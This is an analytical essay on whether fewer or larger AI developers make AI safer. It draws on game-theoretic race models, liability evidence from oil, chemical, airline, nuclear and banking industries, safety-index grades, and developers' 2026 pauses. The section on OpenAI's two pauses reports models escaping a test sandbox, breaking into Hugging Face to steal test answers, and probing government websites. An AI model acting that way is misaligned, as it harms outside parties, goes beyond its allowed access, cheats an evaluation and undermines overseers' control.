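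This happens because extra speed is most valuable when the race is close. If one of two developers slows down, its rival becomes the clear favourite and gains less from going faster. With five developers, each starts with only a 20 per cent chance of winning. When one slows down, the others' chances improve but the outcome is still uncertain, so extra speed is worth more to them. This is a better argument for having two or three developers than the claim that fewer is safer, because it explains how one careful developer could influence the rest.

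Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. According to UChicago Harris, they found that if one developer can convince its competitors that it will go slowly and invest in safety, they should slow down too, which can leave every developer better off. Gan's formula suggests that this is less likely in a crowded industry.

Bueno de Mesquita suggested that these incentives might also explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A developer could want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. A common rule would still leave developers tempted to cheat, because one that secretly went faster while the others complied would get the full benefit of a head start. The rule therefore works only if someone can check compliance.

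### Slowing down without a common rule

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) started from this exchange and asked when developers would stop without such an agreement.

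In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two developers advance until each decides to stop for good, and the risk depends on how far the leader goes. The developers go at least as far as a monopolist would. But if each can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. A developer that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two developers, because each one that stops can expect the rest to follow one by one.

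The number of developers may therefore matter less than how well they can see what the others are doing and how much they trust each other. Two developers may race until disaster strikes if news that one has stopped would take too long to reach the other. The same happens if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop, even when both would prefer to stop.

Real developers can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this as a race between two developers who can change speed at any time, while knowledge of how to make AI safe improves at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced developer gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both developers' profits. The developers can race at full speed or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

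Let λ measure the hazard of racing and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the developers' top speed. Each developer's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the developers start level with each other and with safety, they behave as follows.

| Hazard of racing | What happens |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They can't sustain pacing |
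| λ between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can last |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing can last, but constant racing can't |

A developer that races instead of pacing gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability in each unit of time. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so both prefer to race when the hazard is below that amount. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up a larger amount, (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard lies between these two amounts, both would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

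For example, if *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, one pair of developers could pace safely while an identical pair raced, only because developers in the two pairs expected different things of their rivals. Having just two developers therefore doesn't determine whether they race. This can happen over a wider range of hazards when a rival's progress does more damage to a developer's profits.

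Pacing is harder when developers can't see each other's progress until a model goes on sale, because one of them can race in private and build a lead before the other can respond. For hazards in the middle range that can't rise past the upper limit, pacing lasts only if developers deploy models soon enough after developing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think developers could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress. This would presumably be easier to arrange with fewer developers.

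This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that developers do best when they know nothing about one another. But in their model, developers choose a level of safety once and can't react later, so learning that a rival is close behind can only encourage them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can use the same knowledge to see that a rival is holding back, and hold back too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes another model, in which publishing capabilities reduces risk except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. Real developers release several AI systems a year and watch one another closely, so models with repeated choices probably describe them better.

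### When more developers do not race harder

Gan's results depend on an assumption about where the hazard comes from. In the table above, the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, so each accounts for a smaller share as their number grows. He also considered the case where each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The lowest *V* that justifies a month's delay is then 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five.

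Each developer after the third makes the others slightly more willing to slow down, because it reduces their chance of winning the prize while they still have their existing businesses to lose. But in the cases Gan calculated, which went up to five developers, total risk rose with each one added because each brought its own hazard. The public may therefore be no safer even if individual developers become more cautious as the industry grows.

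Gan's most surprising result is that complete openness would end the race. If every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also advance them all and raise their shared hazard. When deciding how much research to do, each would weigh the whole hazard against the gain from arriving sooner, as under a common rule, so the number of developers would no longer matter.

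Today's open-weight models are far from this ideal. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't reveal all the research behind it, and the best open models still lag by about three months. A three-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.25 at Gan's value of κ, so part of the incentive to race would remain. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published research without slowing down themselves, and criminals, who could use it too.

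Competition can even make developers wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modelled two companies that can deploy an AI system now or test it privately first. Early deployment shows whether the system is safe, and since the companies use similar technology, each learns something from the other's experience. The company that deploys first wins a larger share of the market but takes the risk.

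Suppose an early launch costs a company $1 billion on average. If going first takes $3 billion in later profits from a rival, each company will launch early whatever the other does. When both launch early, neither gains an advantage and both lose $1 billion. If going first takes only $500 million, each would rather wait, even if the other launches early.

Choi and colleagues found that the balance between these motives depends partly on how likely a system is to be unsafe. As that probability rises, the companies first race to deploy too early, then deploy later than would be best for their combined profits, and finally both wait, as they would if they were cooperating. In some cases they could settle on either racing or waiting, and if they race, it is only because each fears missing out. Companies with more similar technologies are also more likely to race, because their systems are more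 likely to both prove safe, which makes an early share of the market more valuable.

Waiting to learn from a rival reduces the companies' combined profits but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would do great harm to society, it is usually best for neither company to deploy early. Their model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. This is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model whose parameters are already public or one that has escaped its developer's control.

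### Expensive compute and a dominant developer

Compute is scarce, and its price can affect safety even if the number of developers stays the same. Jensen and colleagues modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but may also make its system harder to keep safe. If a developer uses *X*ₚ units of compute for performance and *X*ₛ for safety,

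performance = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety = *A* × *X*ₛ^α ÷ performance^θ

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the compute is, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more of it, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 per cent chance. (These α and β have nothing to do with Fudenberg and Koh's.)

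A developer that doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half and θ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 2.8 to 1, and the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 80 to 74 per cent. If θ is one half, the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1 and the chance to 83 per cent. Jensen and colleagues found that, for identical developers, a higher price of compute makes AI safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Scarce compute therefore improves safety when performance grows faster than developers can make it safe. Otherwise, it leaves them with too little to spend on safety.

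They also found that making compute very cheap for a single developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as we like. When its rivals can no longer compete, that developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety. This supports the idea that a dominant developer could be careful, provided it expects to suffer from a disaster itself.

A modest subsidy to one developer, however, increased the risk in many of the cases examined, because the developer spent much of the extra compute on competing. Favouring the most careful developer usually improved safety if that developer thought safety much harder to achieve than its rivals did, but often reduced it if the difference was only moderate. Some people support a developer they consider somewhat more responsible than the others, hoping it will stay ahead. These results suggest that such support could intensify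 the race unless it gave the developer a decisive lead.

### The assumptions that matter most

None of these models has been tested empirically, since nobody has observed an AI catastrophe or changed the number of leading developers to see what happens. Their results depend heavily on the value of being first. When Gan halved κ, the value of a head start, the risk in a race between three developers fell from 75 to 49 per cent, a slightly larger drop than he found from removing one of them. If competitors can match a leading model within months and customers can easily switch, being first may be worth little, and a policy that kept it that way could reduce risk as much as a merger.

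Being first would be worth far more if AI systems took over AI research and a small lead grew quickly. κ would then be higher, and when Gan doubled it, three developers raced as fast as they could. In that case, the argument for having fewer developers would be stronger, but having two instead of one would also be more dangerous.

Delay also has to make AI safer. In Gan's model it does, because safety researchers keep learning while capabilities advance more slowly. If they learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and neither a common rule nor a smaller industry would help. The benefit of delay is also smaller when the period is very short. If the period would last nine or twelve months at full speed instead of 18, Gan's three developers race as fast as they can.

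Scarce compute has so far left several large developers in the race. Gan's formula suggests that even if only two survived, their size would not stop them from racing. He assumed a prize worth three times each developer's existing business, which gives a threshold of 5 per cent for two developers. If each business were worth as much as the prize, the developers would be more cautious because they had more to lose, and the threshold would fall to 3 per cent, still 12 times what they would accept under a common rule. Even if their businesses were so valuable that the prize hardly mattered, the threshold would be 0.5 per cent, twice the common rule's, because each would still ignore half of the shared hazard.

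## How size relates to safety in other hazardous industries

Unlike AI, the oil, chemical, airline, nuclear and banking industries have decades of records of accidents or failures, which economists have used to study whether firms with more to lose take more care.

### Texas oil producers

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal, or "plug", it. An unplugged well can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. Plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. A company that goes bankrupt can escape this cost and leave the state with an "orphan" well.

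In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. A producer could deposit money with the state, or pay an insurer to promise to cover the environmental costs if the producer failed. Insurers charged more to firms with weak finances or bad safety records, so those firms had to pay in advance for damage they might once have left to others.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested Shavell's judgment-proof theory using the law that required firms to post a bond. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms that already had to post a bond with similar firms that didn't yet. Many small firms left the industry that year, while the largest fifth of firms hardly reacted.

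| Firms by size | Left the industry in the year before the rule | Left in the year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The smallest 80 per cent of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent. Before the law, they had violated water-protection rules more than three times as often per lease (an area a firm has the right to drill) as the industry as a whole. Their violation rate fell by a third after the law. Small firms leaving the industry had abandoned about nine orphan wells per 100 leases, and that rate fell by two-thirds. Large firms had abandoned fewer than two per 100 leases, and Boomhower found no clear change in their rate.

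Something else could have improved safety at the same time, such as a change in the oil price or another new rule. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, where no similar improvement occurred. Blowouts (uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent in Texas, or by 51 per cent after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. He couldn't reliably match blowouts to firms, so these figures don't show whether small firms had been causing them.

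This is good evidence that firms take less care when they can't be made to pay, but the firms were tiny. The smallest fifth each had less than about $27,000 a year in revenue, which might not pay for plugging a single well. A firm with just over $1 million a year was in the largest fifth. The comparison is therefore between firms that couldn't afford ordinary damages and firms that mostly could, and we can't infer from it whether a company worth $1 trillion is more careful than one worth $10 billion.

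The bonds did not solve the problem for good, either. Cowan (2026), in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise*, reports that the state's bill for dealing with orphan wells had reached a record $202 million.

### Moving the danger to someone else

Large firms may look careful partly because they sell their riskiest assets. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four American states from 1992 to 2023. In a typical year, 8 per cent of wells changed operators. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, usually to a smaller firm.

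Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had stayed with the same operator. The difference depended on the buyer. Compared with wells that large firms kept, wells that small firms kept were about 4 points less likely to have been plugged, and wells that large firms sold to small firms were about 9 points less likely.

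Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small firm with low running costs can make money from a well that a large one would close. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But lower costs don't explain why the buyers so often left wells unplugged after production stopped. Whatever the sellers intended, a count of accidents at large firms would leave out the damage from wells those firms had sold.

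Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, found signs of the same behaviour across the American economy. They examined dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause cancer decades later. The delay gives a company time to move dangerous work into a separate small firm, which may no longer exist when the victims sue. They found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries grew in the 1970s, when courts were enforcing this kind of liability more aggressively.

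Their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Texas because comparisons between industries can reflect other differences, as Boomhower (2015) pointed out in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*. Hazardous industries might have gained small firms for reasons unrelated to liability, such as new technology. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states with different liability rules for pollution. They found that making polluters pay regardless of fault reduced accidental releases, except among the smallest firms. Small firms seemed to have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

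A large company can also keep a dangerous business and let the law protect it from that business's debts. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*. When a subsidiary can't pay to clean up a toxic site, the government may try to make its parent company pay. Before 1998, courts in some regions held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court limited liability, as courts in other regions already had, to parents that had run the polluting plant themselves or had abused the corporate form.

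The decision therefore gave parents new protection in some regions and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, including plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals. Plants whose parents gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. The increase was about 17 per cent when the parent was publicly listed.

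The plants made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes, and they didn't produce more goods. The increase in pollution came mainly from subsidiaries with weak finances, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already faced environmental claims. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives gained more from a volatile share price.

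Plants in the affected regions that had no parent company did not pollute more, which suggests that changes in the local economy or public attitudes did not cause the increase. A change by the regulator is harder to rule out. Akey and Appel acknowledge that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries, since it could no longer expect the parent to pay. Even if it did, plants polluted more once it became harder to make their parents pay.

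### Profits, ownership and accidents

Airlines allow a more direct test of size. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year (the share of revenue left after running costs), adjusting for the length of its flights, its experience and where it flew.

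An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7 per cent fewer accidents per flight. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. Rose found a larger effect when she compared each airline with itself over time. That comparison excludes lasting differences in the quality of management, which might otherwise explain both higher profits and fewer accidents.

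Small, medium and large airlines that were breaking even had similar accident rates, although the estimates were imprecise. Among small airlines, each percentage-point drop in profit margin was associated with 2 to 3 per cent more accidents, while large airlines showed no clear effect. This difference between small and large airlines was not statistically significant in the accident data, but it was in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. There, each percentage-point drop in a small airline's margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent more reported incidents.

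Large airlines may have been steadier because they could borrow more easily in a bad year. Rose also suggested that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may have inspected them more closely. If so, the results reflect the regulator's scrutiny as much as the airlines' size. Rose had to leave out commuter carriers, so even the small airlines in her sample were among the larger ones in the industry.

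In more recent research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen found that they had the most accidents when their profits were close to target, according to Brigham Young University. For every 10 per cent by which profits missed or exceeded the target, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. One explanation is that managers are most tempted to cut corners when a small saving decides whether they reach their goal. If so, a large company trying to meet investors' expectations could be more dangerous than one that has already missed them.

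Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that remained under price regulation, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and several measures of it improved, including the number of fires and workers' radiation exposure.

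The new owners could earn large profits whenever a reactor was running, so an unsafe event that forced it to close was expensive. Hausman thinks this encouraged better maintenance, which would also explain why the reactors generated more electricity. Her explanation requires a regulator willing to close an unsafe plant. She warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules, or at a plant that is about to close anyway, where the owner has few future profits to lose.

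The improvement itself is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied to their criticisms in the same journal. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales didn't make reactors noticeably more dangerous.

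None of this measures the risk of a meltdown, so Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer small failures were also less likely to have a disaster. The owners' liability for a disaster is also limited. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), the law at the time required plants to have about $660 million of cover for nuclear accidents. An accident like the one at Chernobyl would cost many times that.

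### Whether concentration makes banks safer

In the other industries, the main question is whether a firm has enough to lose. Economists who study banks have also debated for decades whether an industry with fewer, more profitable firms is safer.

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to its depositors. If the government insures the deposits, depositors have little reason to care how the bank uses their money, and its shareholders may gain from gambling with it. Michael Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that limits on competition had once kept American banks from gambling this way. A bank licence was valuable while few others could get one, and a bank that failed would lose it. As competition increased, licences lost value and banks had less reason to be careful.

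Keeley tested this on large American banks, using the gap between a bank's market value and the book value of its assets as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power had more capital to absorb losses. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors thought them safer. The link with capital is partly a result of how Keeley measured it, because a high share price raises both his measure of market power and his measure of capital. The interest rates are better evidence, although a well-run bank might have a high share price and low risk without any protection from competitors.

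In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued that Keeley's side had overlooked the borrowers. Banks with few competitors charge more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest have a reason to take bigger risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one has a 95 per cent chance of returning $120, and the risky one has a 75 per cent chance of returning $123. If a project fails, it returns nothing and the business can't repay the loan.

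| Interest on the loan | Business's expected profit from the safe project | Expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.25 | $13.50 |
| 12% | $7.60 | $8.25 |

The business chooses the safe project at 5 per cent interest and the risky one at 12 per cent, which raises the chance that it can't repay from 5 to 25 per cent. A bank with market power could therefore have more bad loans even if it was trying to be careful. But it also earns more from the borrowers who repay, which gives it a larger cushion against losses, so the theory alone doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

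In *Bank concentration, competition, and crises*, Thorsten Beck, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine (2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Banking crises were less likely in countries where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely where regulations and institutions restricted competition. These findings are compatible because a country can have a few large banks that compete hard with one another. They suggest that protection from competitors was probably not what made concentrated banking systems safer.

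A comparison between countries can't prove that concentration prevents banking crises, since countries with concentrated banking systems may differ in other ways that prevent them. The data also end a decade before the 2008 financial crisis, when several of the world's largest banks needed government rescues.

The best-documented way that size makes a bank more dangerous is by leading people to expect the government to rescue it. In 1984, after the government had rescued Continental Illinois, a federal regulator told Congress that some banks were too big to fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in the banks thought to be covered rose while shares in other banks fell, so investors evidently considered the protection valuable.

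There is also evidence that such support affects how banks behave. Gara Afonso, João Santos and James Traina (2014), in *Do "Too-Big-To-Fail" Banks Take On More Risk?*, used a rating agency's judgments of how likely governments were to support particular banks. Banks that were more likely to get support later had more loans that borrowers were failing to repay. The expected rescue may not fully explain this link, because governments may be more willing to support the banks that matter most to the economy, and those banks may lend differently for other reasons. But the link is what we would expect if a rescue removed part of the cost of failure.

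### How far the comparison with AI goes

The results on liability probably apply to AI where its harms resemble those of a leaking well or a toxic site. If an AI system gives bad medical advice or causes a factory accident, a court may be able to identify who was responsible and order compensation that a large company can pay. We should then expect a developer with substantial assets to take more care than one with almost none. Judging by the Texas law, compulsory bonds could make small developers more careful but would also drive some of them out of the market.

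Most of the harms in these studies were small compared with the assets of a large firm. Cleaning up one of the worst toxic sites in the United States costs $43 million on average, according to research that Akey and Appel cite. Even big companies could not pay much larger bills. The EPA brought claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion against three chemical and mining companies. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered only a fraction of the money.

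In the worst AI disasters, every developer would be too small to pay for the harm it caused. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for 1 per cent of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the same share of an average toxic clean-up that a firm with $430,000 in assets could pay. If we judge by the ratio of assets to harm, the small drillers of Texas are a better guide than the large ones to how the largest AI companies would treat a catastrophic risk.

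AI companies could probably move danger elsewhere in similar ways. A developer could leave a risky use of its model to a small customer with few assets, much as oil companies sell old wells. A cloud owner can profit from a developer's success by renting it computers and owning shares in it, without being liable for harm done by the developer's models. Nobody has measured how often AI companies use such arrangements to avoid liability. But the studies of wells and toxic waste are a reason to ask who would have to pay for a given harm, instead of assuming that the richest company involved would.

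AI also lacks the accident records that made these studies possible. Even with data on about 980 accidents, about 120 of them fatal, Rose had trouble telling whether small and large airlines differed. Researchers could count smaller AI failures, as Hausman did with reactors, but these may have little to do with the worst risks. Customers notice when a model makes frequent mistakes, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix them. The developer has less reason to look for a rare tendency to deceive users, and fixing the frequent mistakes would not necessarily remove that tendency.

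A nuclear operator loses money every day its reactor is shut down, so avoiding small failures helps it make a profit. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in a model can often keep selling it while investigating. The developer may lose more by stopping than by continuing, unless a regulator or its customers make it stop.

The firms in these studies also had little reason to hurry. An oil producer that finishes a well a month before its neighbour gains no lasting control of the market, and an airline that spends an extra day on maintenance doesn't lose the industry to a rival. An AI developer in a race can lose far more from a delay, so it may take less care than an airline with as much to lose from an accident.

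Regulators help explain the good safety record of large firms in almost every case. The FAA could ground an unsafe airline, and the nuclear regulator could close a reactor. In Texas, a producer that didn't post a bond could not renew its licence. AI regulators are much newer and have no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe, so an AI company of the same size faces less of the pressure that may have kept those firms careful.

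## How AI developers of different sizes have behaved

The clearest example of a large AI company holding back is Google's handling of its chatbot LaMDA. Google presented LaMDA in May 2021, but for more than a year hardly anyone outside the company could use it. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2023 that two Google engineers had pressed the company to let the public try an earlier version. Executives refused because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and both engineers left in 2021 to start their own company.

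OpenAI, then far smaller than Google, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting that December, Google employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to Jennifer Elias of CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, replied that wrong answers would do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

That caution lasted only a few more weeks. In January 2023, Nico Grant of the New York Times reported that Google was willing to take more risk with AI products and had created a faster route through its ethics reviews. On 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard had an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public the next month anyway.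 Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it. Google said responsible AI was still a priority.

Google's size explains the original delay well. It had a reputation to protect, as Dean argued, and a search business that a chatbot might have undermined. But Google was just as large in February as in November, and the main change was that it now had a popular competitor. The delay is also weak evidence about how Google would handle catastrophic risks, because the company was mostly worried about false or offensive answers that would embarrass it.

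### Compute and safety grades

One company's history can't show whether large developers are generally more careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a broader comparison because it grades the safety practices of nine developers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and in 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The table compares the index's grades with the developers' ranks in Epoch AI's compute estimates, which cover only five of the nine.

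| Developer | Rank by compute, December 2025 | Overall grade (score), July 2026 | Grade for existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1 | C (2.28) | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | C (2.01) | D | Yes |
| Meta | 4 | D+ (1.32) | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | No estimate | D− (0.88) | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No estimate | D− (0.87) | F | No |
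| SpaceXAI (xAI in the index) | 5 | F (0.65) | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No estimate | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | No estimate | F (0.33) | F | No |

To produce the grades, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and whether it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies across six areas, with each expert grading the areas they knew best. One area, existential safety, covers preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

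Among the five developers with compute estimates, those with more compute tended to get better grades. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rank one place lower for safety than for compute, and Anthropic ranks two places higher. The squared differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation across the five developers is 0.7.

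Five companies are too few for this correlation to establish much. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would still agree at least this closely about 12 per cent of the time. Without SpaceXAI, the correlation falls to 0.4, and chance alone would produce at least that much agreement 38 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain enough that Google DeepMind might rank first for compute, which would make the five-company correlation 0.6.

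The pattern looks different if size means wealth instead of compute. Google and Meta had large, profitable businesses long before the AI boom, yet they got lower grades than OpenAI and Anthropic, which had far fewer assets of their own. Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology companies, scored almost the same as Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese firm. The reviewers thought both Chinese companies' grades owed more to the country's regulation than to any safety leadership of their own.

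The grades also partly measure how much a company publishes. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the survey. The five companies that answered it got the five highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but large companies can also more easily spare staff to write policies and fill in questionnaires. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

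Comparing the same company over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI had about four times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, but its grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 index to C in July 2026. Over the same period, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, so small changes may mean little, but there is no sign that companies became safer as they grew.

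Leadership might explain some of the differences. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a deployment without the executives' consent. If executives have the final say at both companies, each company's caution depends a great deal on who is in charge. But the grades can't separate the effects of leadership and size, because each company has only one set of leaders at a time.

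### OpenAI's two pauses

Grades mostly reflect what a company writes down and discloses. Sacrifices for safety are better evidence of caution, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some delay.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a *sandbox*, an isolated testing environment. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the models were taking a test of their hacking ability. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests.

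On 18 August, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Axios described the pause as a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety policy calls "critical".

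The pause had little visible effect on OpenAI's products. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched Astra, and demand for it was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Sam Altman had also told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

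OpenAI had to stop again on its own before any such agreement, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. This time, KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

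*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a research model goes to staff, and another before it goes to the public.

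The second pause lasted 11 days and cost OpenAI, as a rough upper limit, about $750 million in wasted computing time. That figure assumes that half of its planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 went to research and training, as in 2025, and that all of that capacity sat idle. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the pause covered only the most capable models and OpenAI could use some of the spare chips for other work. It had recently been turning away customers for lack of capacity, so some of those chips may even have earned money. The harm to OpenAI's competitive position may have been greater than the financial loss.

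The incidents explain these pauses better than OpenAI's size does. OpenAI was one of the two largest users of compute at the end of 2025, but it stopped frontier training only after its models had attacked outside systems. Competition might explain why both pauses were short. Pausing after an accident helps when the first accident is small enough to learn from. OpenAI had two such accidents within about three months, and the second happened after it had tried to fix the causes of the first.

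### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. He wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

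Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start, falling six weeks behind would reduce Anthropic's odds of beating a given rival by about 10 per cent. But that delay may do little for everyone else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought their model's figure was slightly too low.

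The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use any they find when pre-training starts. To postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks, a company would have to slow that research too.

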